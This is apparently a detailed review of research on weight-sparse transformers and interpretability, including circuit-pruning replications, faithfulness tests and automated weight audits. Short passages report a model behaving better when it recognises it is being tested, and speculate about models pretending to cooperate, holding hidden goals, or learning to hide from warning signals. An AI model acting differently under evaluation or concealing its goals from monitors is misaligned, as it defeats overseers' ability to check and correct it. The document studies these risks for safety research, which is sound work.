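A chip designed to use scattered weights efficiently would help only partly. It would need wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense design would fill with more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, though they could come closer than they do now.

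Existing software for sparse matrices was mostly built for other purposes. Engineers often prune language models to make them cheaper to run, but they usually set only 30 to 70 per cent of the weights to zero, according to *Celty* (2026). Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* that no existing GPU program for sparse matrices outperformed ordinary dense multiplication when around 50 per cent of the weights were zero, and they propose a faster one. Programs for much sparser matrices are often designed for scientific computing, according to *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), which also describes Flash-LLM. Flash-LLM stores the weights in compressed form and rebuilds dense blocks on the chip. This reduces how much data has to move, but the Tensor Cores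 still multiply the zeros.

Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. For each weight matrix, a training step requires three large multiplications. One calculates the layer's output, another passes the error back to the previous layer, and a third calculates the gradient of every weight. The first two use the sparse weight matrix, so better software could skip its zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices, one of activations and one of errors. In a dense model all three require about the same amount of arithmetic, so even if the first two took no time, this part of training would be at most three times as fast.

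Most of the gradients in the third multiplication don't matter, because the program soon resets nearly all the weights to zero and keeps only the largest. But the program has to calculate the updates to determine which weights will be largest. Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to estimate which ones will be, or to spread the search over many steps.

The optimiser, AdamW, also stores a running average of each weight's gradients and another of their squares. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, that is 2,000 stored averages for each nonzero weight. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, training got worse.

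Some of the other inefficiencies look easier to reduce. Moving gradually from dense to sparse would take a great deal of compute in a large model, because the model is far from sparse for much of its training. But schedules that removed most of the weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. Finding the largest entries took significant time until the researchers replaced sorting with a search for the right cutoff. Many neurons also die during training but still use compute, and better ways of reviving them would put more of that compute to use.

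The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore comes partly from choices made for a research project. Gao and colleagues kept the dense software because it let them change their experiments quickly. They believe the remaining problems can be solved, but doubt that anyone could greatly scale up the models without solving them. They are also interested in weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models.

### Why faster activation sparsity does not settle the matter

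Sparsity in the activations can already save time on current GPUs. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained models with up to two billion weights, using an L1 penalty on the activations of the MLP neurons. They also wrote GPU programs to exploit the resulting zeros. In the largest model, an average of only 24 neurons per layer were active on each token.

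That model processed text 20.5 per cent faster than an ordinary model of the same size and trained 21.9 per cent faster, although it was trained with larger batches and used more memory. It averaged 48.8 per cent accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.1 per cent for the ordinary model. The speed advantage grew with size. A sparse model with half a billion weights ran 17 per cent faster than an ordinary model of that size but trained slightly more slowly.

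Each MLP layer in these models has three weight matrices. The program multiplies the layer's input by the whole first matrix, and a ReLU turns almost all the results into zeros. For each neuron that is still active, the program reads one column of the second matrix and one row of the third, and skips the rest. The GPU can read these columns and rows efficiently because each is a complete line of weights.

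In a weight-sparse model, the zeros are scattered within the rows and columns, so the program can skip few whole rows or columns. During training, if an MLP neuron in Cetin and colleagues' models is inactive on a token, that token contributes nothing to the gradients of the neuron's weights, so the program can skip those calculations. Gao and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs a gradient for every weight, including those at zero.

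If MLP layers account for 80 per cent of a model's arithmetic, as Cetin and colleagues say of larger models, skipping nearly all the arithmetic in two of the three MLP matrices removes about half of the total. Yet the two-billion-weight model took only 17 per cent less time to process the same text. This is still a net gain because the model is about as capable as a dense one of the same size. A weight-sparse model would have to become at least 100 times more efficient to break even.

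The models are also still dense, so their full weight matrices have to stay in memory, as *Celty* points out, and their connections are no easier to trace.

Activation sparsity may still be a more efficient way to get readable neurons. Korznikov and colleagues found that loss in their activation-sparse models followed a power law in width and sparsity, and concluded that a moderate increase in width could make up for extreme sparsity. They also traced compact circuits in these models. Their result makes it less certain that researchers need to accept the full inefficiency of sparse weights, but the same power law may not hold when the weights are sparse.

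### How large the models have become

Gao and colleagues report that it is difficult to scale models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The abstract of their 2026 ICML version repeats this limit, as does the survey by Barez and colleagues. As of early December 2026, no published language model appears to have passed it while keeping its circuits small.

The limit applies to models that need to be readable, and other models can have more nonzero weights. Sheng and Fu's models of logical proofs have 42 million to 312 million, but they are far less sparse than the models in the main experiment.

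Money and engineering may not be enough to raise the limit. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' online summary, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method could reach circuits for things like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that, even if all goes well, complex behaviours in more capable models would have extremely large circuits that people might need AI tools to understand. They also allow for a worse possibility, that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, cheaper training would produce larger sparse models without making them understandable.

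### Whether full understanding is worth pursuing

Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, this way. They want to build a series of readable models, eventually as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If sparse and dense models of different sizes use the same basic mechanisms, researchers could learn these mechanisms from the readable models and look for them in frontier models.

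Their other proposal is to train a sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and connect it to a frontier model with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations. The results could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

Both proposals rest on assumptions that nobody has tested at scale. The evidence for shared mechanisms, such as the finding that dense models also fail on long nested lists, is still indirect. The second proposal needs less compute, but deception is much harder to isolate than bracket closing. It can occur in almost any text and may draw on much of what a model has learned, so an explanation that works on selected examples could fail on others.

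Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the larger goal is achievable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that nobody can compress a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model would not have needed to be so large. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it is likely to omit the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

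This is a good argument against a single short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a large collection of explanations that each cover one behaviour. The explanation of the bracket circuit is short, and it predicted unusual cases that the researchers had not yet tried. But in a discussion of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Leo Gao, a commenter pointed out that to be certain about one behaviour, a person has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change it, which requires some knowledge of the whole model.

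Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that safety doesn't require understanding mechanisms. Meteorologists predict the weather without following each molecule, and researchers can likewise find and alter patterns of activity across many neurons without knowing what each neuron does. They describe the returns from a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this with examples of work that led to better models, including a 2013 study of image networks whose method helped its authors find a leading image classifier. These examples are evidence against the claim that interpretability has achieved nothing, but they give less support to full reverse engineering, because partial understanding was enough in each case.

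Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind takes a position between these two. It used to aim for complete reverse engineering but has moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda described the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first and judges them by whether they succeed on a concrete task.

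The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was in a test. Anthropic researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They understood very little of what else was happening in the model, and more elaborate methods did no better.

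Nanda and colleagues acknowledge progress on models designed to be interpretable but see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models. They are also wary of drawing conclusions from very small models, which may have quirks that larger ones lack. They accept ambitious work as "one bet among several", but think an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

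Gao's essay defends the ambitious approach on two grounds. The first is that behaviour alone may not distinguish between two explanations, such as a model being cooperative or only pretending to be. He compares simpler methods to finding a bug by printing a program's values one at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can quickly reveal several mistaken assumptions. The Sonnet example partly supports this argument, because behavioural tests had become misleading. But it also counts against Gao, because a simple intervention exposed the problem.

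His second argument is about future models, which may be very different from current ones. A method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, and understanding why it works gives researchers a better chance of knowing when it will fail. A commenter adds that training a model against a simple warning signal can teach it to hide whatever set off the signal. Deeper understanding might let researchers correct the underlying cause instead.

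Gao's next target is a readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which is a more modest goal than GPT-3. He thinks better measures of interpretability could lead to such a model, and that studying it would show how to build the next one. Sparse training could then be useful even if it never scaled to frontier models. He also disagrees that ambitious interpretability work lacks clear tests of progress. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so there is plenty of room to improve.

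The disagreement is partly about what should count as improvement. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious methods by how well they work on practical tasks, not by how closely an explanation approximates a model. They suggest a task that would suit both sides, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to find it. If using a weight-sparse model let researchers find a goal that methods needing less compute had missed, that would be a strong argument for the extra compute.

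## Replication: whether the small circuits are what the model really uses

Gao and colleagues found their circuits by searching for the smallest set of nodes that could still do a task. Such a search may find the nodes the full model relies on, or it may find nodes that happen to do the task once everything else is frozen, in a way the full model never uses. Jacob Drori looked for this problem in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication he published in February 2026 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

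### Smaller circuits on simple stories

Drori trained four two-layer language models on two billion tokens of simple stories. One is dense, with 128 residual channels and 1.4 million weights. The other three are sparse, with 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 residual channels. Between one in 64 and one in 500 of their weights are nonzero, or 0.5 to 1.3 million per model. He then pruned each model on three tasks.

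| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject pronoun | "when mia was at the park," | "she" |
| Object pronoun | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him", meaning Leo |
| Punctuation | "why do you want that key" | "?" and not "." |

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights, so this is a looser comparison than the original.

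The circuits also looked readable. In the object-pronoun circuit that Drori describes, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. One of its value channels is negative on male names, and another contributes positively on female names. The head's output is therefore positive when the first name is female, which makes "him" less likely.

This description uses activations from the pruned model, in which everything outside the circuit is switched off. In other tests, Drori checked whether the full model works the same way.

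### A circuit for a nonsense rule

In one test, Drori changed the correct answers in the subject-pronoun task so that the next word had to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A model would not learn this rule from ordinary stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, equivalent to a probability of about 95 per cent on the required word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

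Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit is larger. But if a search can find a small circuit for a rule the model does not follow, finding a small circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it. A two-layer model with 1,024 channels has about 22,500 nodes if its MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream, which gives the search about 10^98 ways to choose 30 of them. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar methods did well on vision tasks by masking networks with random weights.

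Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar test on an image classifier. The search had to find a circuit that gave one class's label to pictures of an unrelated class. The circuits in the dense model used 19 per cent of the nodes and were 92.9 per cent accurate on new images. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, leaving no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5 per cent, close to guessing.

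The search therefore can't produce just any behaviour. It seems good at taking a distinction the model already makes and connecting it to the wrong output. This would also explain the result on the nonsense task, since a model that chooses between "he" and "she" must already distinguish male names from female ones.

### Nodes that change their meaning

The real tasks had problems as well. One circuit for the subject-pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but the circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the pruned model the head gives every token equal attention. The pruned model can still do the task because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. With eight tokens, an equal average passes on an eighth of the name's signal, which is enough if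 the other tokens add little.

According to Drori, the full model could not have done the task this way, presumably because other tokens also affect those values when the whole network runs. Anyone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name.

Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning, and gives three examples of nodes that changed.

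| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, object pronoun | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, object pronoun | Shows the first person's gender at the last token | Does not depend on the first person at the last token |
| MLP output, punctuation | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions at the last token |

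The first change may be fairly harmless. If the node goes from 1 on male names and 0 on female names to 0 and −1, pruning has only subtracted a constant, and the difference between male and female names is the same. The other two changes are more serious, because in the full model these nodes do not carry the information they carry in the circuit.

### One hundred searches, two different rules

Drori's generalisation test is the clearest evidence that a circuit can give different answers from its model. It uses the object-pronoun task, but the prompts used for pruning always name one male and one female person. On those prompts, choosing the pronoun that matches the first person gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. The two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender.

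| Prompt | Correct | Match the first person | Opposite of the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged" | him | him | her |

Counting only "him" and "her", the full model, which has 3,072 channels, gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89 per cent on opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent on same-gender prompts. It must rely mainly on the first person mentioned, because a model that used only the second rule would do very badly on same-gender prompts.

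Drori ran the pruning program 100 times on this model, each time with different random starting values for the switches and a different order of examples. He discarded the 23 runs whose loss did not fall below 0.15 and tested the other 77 circuits on same-gender prompts. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero. These circuits used the second rule, although all 77 came from the same model and had passed the usual test.

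The full model may use the second person's gender a little, and the search could then find a circuit by strengthening that use. A rough calculation suggests how small the second person's contribution could be. The probabilities of 89 per cent on opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent on same-gender ones correspond to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of 2.09 and 1.45. Suppose each person's gender contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds, and the two contributions add up on opposite-gender prompts and oppose each other on same-gender ones. The first person then contributes 1.77 and the second 0.32. A circuit needs log-odds of about 1.8 to pass the test, so one that uses only the second person would have to make that contribution almost six times as strong as in the full model.

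Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably remove these circuits. But the researcher first has to think of the alternative rule, and most tasks have many possible alternatives.

The circuits' sizes may be more stable than their contents. When Zhang searched the same image model twice with the examples in the same order, the two circuits were about the same size. Of all the nodes that appeared in either one, 65 per cent appeared in both.

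### Parts that cancel

A commenter on Drori's post who had seen similar failures in other work suggested that they can happen when a search is able to remove many nodes at once, because it can choose nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel.

Suppose a model's output is s + a − b, where a and b are always equal on the task. Let s be 2, and let a and b both be 5.

| What is removed | Output |
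|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| a and b | 2 |
| Only a | −3 |
| Only b | 7 |
| Only s | 0 |

The search will remove a and b, because a smaller circuit with the same output scores better. The remaining circuit, s, is sufficient, and it passes the necessity test because removing s from the full model changes the output from 2 to 0. But the circuit omits a and b, which each affect the output more than s does. On other inputs, where a is 5 and b is 1, the model returns 6 and the circuit still returns 2.

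Removing a node that cancels another can also create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Suppose node a makes the word "when" more likely after female names and node b makes it less likely by the same amount, so the full model shows no effect. Removing only b makes "when" much more likely after those names. A search over thousands of nodes could produce the nonsense rule this way.

Mean ablation does not prevent this. If a and b vary together between 4 and 6 and both average 5, freezing them at 5 cancels them just as removing them does.

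### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Before a transformer makes its prediction, a final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Pruning removes most of what the network writes to the stream, so the stream shrinks, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies whatever remains.

For example, suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the channel that favours the correct answer, and the circuit keeps only one of them.

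| | Channel before normalisation | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Circuit with one node | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with one node, divisor frozen | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The circuit has only a tenth of the nodes and has lost nine tenths of the signal, but it still gives the same answer as the full model. This could also explain how a weak contribution from the second person becomes strong enough to pass the test.

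To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers that its normalisation steps divided by, and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024, which surprised him. He had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task before the 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. Drori still thinks freezing these numbers is right in principle, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

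Zhang found that exact freezing could fail. Replacing activations with their averages sometimes made the stream much larger than normal, and dividing by the full model's number then caused an overflow. Nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang instead divided by the larger of the full model's number and the pruned model's, which prevents amplification without causing an overflow.

This choice affected the comparison between dense and sparse models. Zhang removed 70 per cent of the image model's weights after training and compared the sparser model's circuits with the original's. With the limit on amplification, the sparser model's circuits used a larger share of all nodes, by 0.77 percentage points. Without the limit, their share was 0.18 points smaller, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Both models were trained dense, so the result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues,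 but it shows that normalisation can change which model appears to have smaller circuits.

### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

An important difference from the original method is that Drori set removed nodes to zero (zero ablation), whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values (mean ablation). He switched early on because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. He later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. For the subject-pronoun task, mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes instead of about 10. A commenter was surprised by this difference because their own group had generally found that zero ablation gave larger circuits.

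It is therefore unclear how far these failures apply to the original circuits. Zero ablation may not be much more disruptive than mean ablation in these models, because most activations at many locations are already zero. One could find out by repeating the nonsense and same-gender tests with mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were necessary, while Drori reports no equivalent test for his. Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation can push a model into states that never normally occur, but argue that this should harm performance "much more often than it helps". That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but a pruning program tries a very large number of combinations and keeps the ones that help, so even rare helpful combinations can end up in the result.

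Before the replication appeared, they had also acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a test that swaps supposedly equivalent activations and replaces supposedly irrelevant ones with values from random text. The replacement step would expose the cancelling parts. For example, if random text gives a = 7 and b = 2, the output changes from 2 to 7, so a and b are relevant.

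Drori suspects causal scrubbing may be too strict and tried a simpler measure. He removed each node of the full model separately, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text and had no obvious meaning. He suspects they mainly keep other activations within their normal range, as a constant would, so he doubts that a good explanation has to include them.

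Another option is activation patching, which replaces activations with their values from an altered prompt. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) recommends this because zero and mean ablation can produce circuits that reflect "compensatory behavior" rather than the normal mechanism. But patching can also miss parts that matter, as it did with the variable names in Gao and colleagues' tasks. It would miss the cancelling parts if a and b were equal on both prompts.

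### Random and adversarial removal

The commenter who described cancellation also suggested addressing it by removing different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. If those nodes are irrelevant, it should not matter which of them are on.

The subsets can be random. In the example with s, a and b, removing a and b independently with probability one half leaves exactly one of them half the time, which reveals the error. Random removal is less effective if the cancellation is spread over many nodes. Suppose there are 100 cancelling pairs, and the nodes in each pair contribute 0.1 and −0.1. The errors from random removal mostly average out, and the output typically stays within about 0.7 of the correct value, 2. An adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging subset, would remove the 100 positive nodes and keep the negative ones, which changes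 the output to −8.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of removal on a small dense language model whose weights they had split into about 10,000 simple parts. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the model for this one prediction, with and without an adversary, and measured the probability of "her" again.

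| | Pruned without an adversary | Pruned with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Everything else removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random removal | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial removal | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks excellent under random removal, but unfaithful when an adversary chooses what to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues report that circuits pruned with random removal alone often seemed unfaithful too, and they think the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits.

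The six parts are not spurious, however, because they correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The small circuit mainly lacks the parts that hold back other predictions, which could explain why it is more confident than the full model. That extra confidence is itself a warning sign, because a circuit should match its model, including the model's uncertainty. For the same reason, Zhang trained circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions rather than the correct labels. That would rule out the nonsense rule, but it wouldn't separate the two pronoun rules, which give the same answers on the prompts used for pruning.

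Adversarial removal can also be too demanding. With enough freedom, an adversary can break even a faithful circuit by combining many small, meaningless effects, as in the example with 100 pairs. The commenter therefore suggests making the adversary choose one pattern of removal for a whole batch of examples. Even with this kind of restriction, the result depends on how long the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the adversary could push their decomposed model's predictions from the original model's, using a divergence that is zero if the two match. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, so someone still has to decide how strong the adversary should be.

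### What the replication leaves open

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method. He thinks we can conclude little from the results about whether weight-sparse training is promising. He recommends finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning program so that its circuits score well on that measure, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

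The circuit for "her" grew 25-fold when Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary. No published study appears to have done this for weight-sparse models. If sparse and dense circuits both grew by that factor, sparse circuits would still be 16 times smaller, but a circuit with nine edges might then have more than 200, too many to read in a day. The advantage would shrink if the current search leaves out more of the sparse model's mechanism than of the dense model's, and grow if it leaves out less.

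The bracket-counting explanation is better supported than most because it correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. For the other tasks, better evidence could come from methods that don't rely on pruned circuits, such as describing single weights, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* does.

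## Automated audits: whether single weights and neurons can be described

In an automated audit, researchers pick parts of a model at random instead of starting from a task. They ask a language model to describe each part, then test the descriptions on new text. They remove at most one part at a time, so the rest of the model keeps running and there is no risk that a search will produce a circuit the model doesn't use. Because the parts are picked at random, the share of descriptions that pass estimates the share for the whole model, including parts that nobody would have chosen to study.

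### Testing a rule for one weight

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) audits single nonzero MLP weights sampled from four models: the Python model of Gao and colleagues, about 99 per cent of whose weights are zero; a sparse and a dense story model from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*; and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text.

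For each weight, they ran the model on the same text with and without it and compared the predictions at every token. They then gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the tokens where the predictions changed most, with eight tokens of context on either side. Gemini generated 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short Python function that returns true or false for any token.

To score a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule is true. A correct rule should undo all the damage:

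recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule is true − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss).

The *inverse* is the same calculation with the weight restored only where the rule is false. It should be zero. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. The weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true of at most half the tokens.

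One weight in Gao and colleagues' model has the rule "the token is `import` or `from`". Deleting it raises the average loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it only at those two tokens removes the whole rise, so recovery is 1 − 0/0.00042 = 1. Restoring it everywhere else removes none of the rise, so the inverse is 1 − 0.00042/0.00042 = 0. The table compares this weight with a weight whose rule fails, from the sparse story model.

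| Rule | Damage left if restored where true | Damage left if restored where false | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` or `from` | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "would" or "could" | 73% | 27% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Recovery and inverse add up to 1 in both rows. They must do so whenever a weight affects only the prediction at the token where it acts, because the rule then splits the damage into two parts. The inverse therefore adds little information for most weights. The limit on breadth is more important, because without that limit a rule that was true of every token would score a perfect 1.

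The limit is generous, though. A rule could pass by covering half of all text and three quarters of the weight's effect, which would describe the weight only loosely. Chance alone should not produce a pass, because a random rule that is true of half the tokens scores about 0.5.

### How many weights pass

With 100 candidate rules per weight, some will fit the original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore retested each weight's best rule on text that Gemini had not seen, first on one new sample and then on ten more. In the strictest test, a weight passes only if its average score over the ten samples reaches 0.75 and is clearly above what noise could produce.

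| Model | Original text | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate was about twice the dense model's on one new sample, and about six times as high in the strict test. Scores were also more stable in the sparse models, where lasting differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia.

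The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, but this range matches no column of the results, and the paper does not explain it. A workshop abstract for the same project, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates on one new sample, which are 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones.

By the strict count, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 90 per cent in the other still fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros are trivially interpretable, so most of the parameters have an explanation. If 99 per cent of weights are zero and 15 per cent of the rest pass, 99.15 per cent of all weights are interpretable, but almost all of those are zeros, which do nothing.

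Some weights may fail because they barely affect the loss. Effects below a millionth of a nat are too close to the noise to measure. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 nats pass the strict test. The dense models have few weights with effects that large, and Pythia's sample had none. Weights with tiny effects are harder to describe, which could make the comparison unfair to the dense models, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

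Other failures come from the method. The rules can test only nearby tokens, so they can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". The pass rate also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, and stronger models did better. The ranking of the four audited models stayed the same, but the percentages partly measure how well the language model writes rules. Newer language models would probably find more rules that pass.

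The choice of text may also have lowered the rate for Gao and colleagues' model. Its training data is not public, so the audit used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a similar problem in a project to label the same model's neurons. Ordinary Python contains names and comments unlike anything in the model's training data, and the text that most activated each neuron often made no sense. Simplifying the code gave clearer results.

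### When a weight matters and what it does

A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. For example, the rule for the `import` weight doesn't describe which next words the weight makes more likely. Two weights could have the same rule and push a neuron in opposite directions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this limit, and their case studies show how much more an analyst has to work out.

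One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules group most of them by how many digits the number has, with separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. An analyst who looked only at the neuron's activations would call it a number detector and miss this grouping.

A neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects:

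- six respond to verbs of speech and raise the neuron's activation
- three respond to verbs of thought, such as "believed", and lower it
- one responds to "would" and "could" and lowers it
- seven respond to commas and full stops
- three have narrower rules, such as one for the word "as".

The weights for verbs of thought suggest that the neuron has to separate two similar groups of verbs. Its activations alone do not show this. The weight for "would" and "could" is the failed example in the first table, but its rule may still be partly right because it fits the pattern of the others. The remaining 66 weights had effects too small to measure, so three quarters of this neuron's connections have no known purpose, even though the model is very sparse.

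The string-closing circuit shows how much the form of the rule matters. One of its weights makes a closing quote less likely while the text is still inside a string. A quotation mark can open or close a string, and the mark alone doesn't show which. For this weight, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while the best rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. Even with those earlier tokens, the rules failed for some weights in the circuit. One input to the double-quote neuron scored 0 and one input to the single-quote neuron scored 0.34.

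Deleting one weight at a time can also miss duplicated mechanisms, because the model may barely change when only one copy is removed. Some weights help on certain tokens and hurt on others, as Turner and colleagues reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread for the connections in their small dense model. The weight for "as" may be an example. Its recovery is 1.22, so the model did slightly better when the weight worked only where its rule was true than when it worked everywhere.

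Lin and colleagues automatically labelled all the MLP neurons and residual channels in Gao and colleagues' model, but warn that the work has "not yet been fully validated". They labelled positive and negative activations separately because both carry meaning. One neuron is most positive on the keyword `for` and most negative on the function name `sorted`. This resembles the accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues described, in which one neuron represents two features with opposite signs. The labels have no published pass rate, so they don't show what share of the neurons people can understand.

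### Limiting active neurons instead of weights

Korznikov and colleagues (October 2026) kept the weights dense and limited the number of active neurons. Their main model has five layers, and in each layer eight of the 8,192 MLP neurons are active on any token. It scored 87 per cent in the description test covered earlier, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for dense models of equal loss or width.

They also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The descriptions fit strong activations better than weak ones. For example, one neuron responds to the colon or dash just before a surprising object appears, but it also responds, at about a tenth of its peak activation, to the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". The automated test sampled active examples in proportion to their activation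 strength, so weak activations like this one had little effect on its results.

By training 35 models with different widths and limits, they fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3 per cent. To cancel this, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. For the main model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.44, close to the measured 1.466.

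The formula comes from small models trained on children's stories, and it has no minimum loss, although no model can predict text perfectly. Widening also left some neurons dead, including 23 per cent of them at the largest width with eight active neurons.

An earlier study on a larger scale found a larger drop in performance. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only 64 channels of the residual stream active on each token, in all but the last two layers. Their largest models have 24 layers and 2,048 channels. The neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens, but the loss rose by 0.22 nats, to about that of a dense model with half as many channels. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64 to 33 per cent, not far above guessing, though the paper describes the effect on benchmarks as small.

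### Circuits of twelve neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits, one prompt at a time. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. They ranked the MLP neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until the circuit gave "eat" at least 95 per cent of the probability that the full model gives it.

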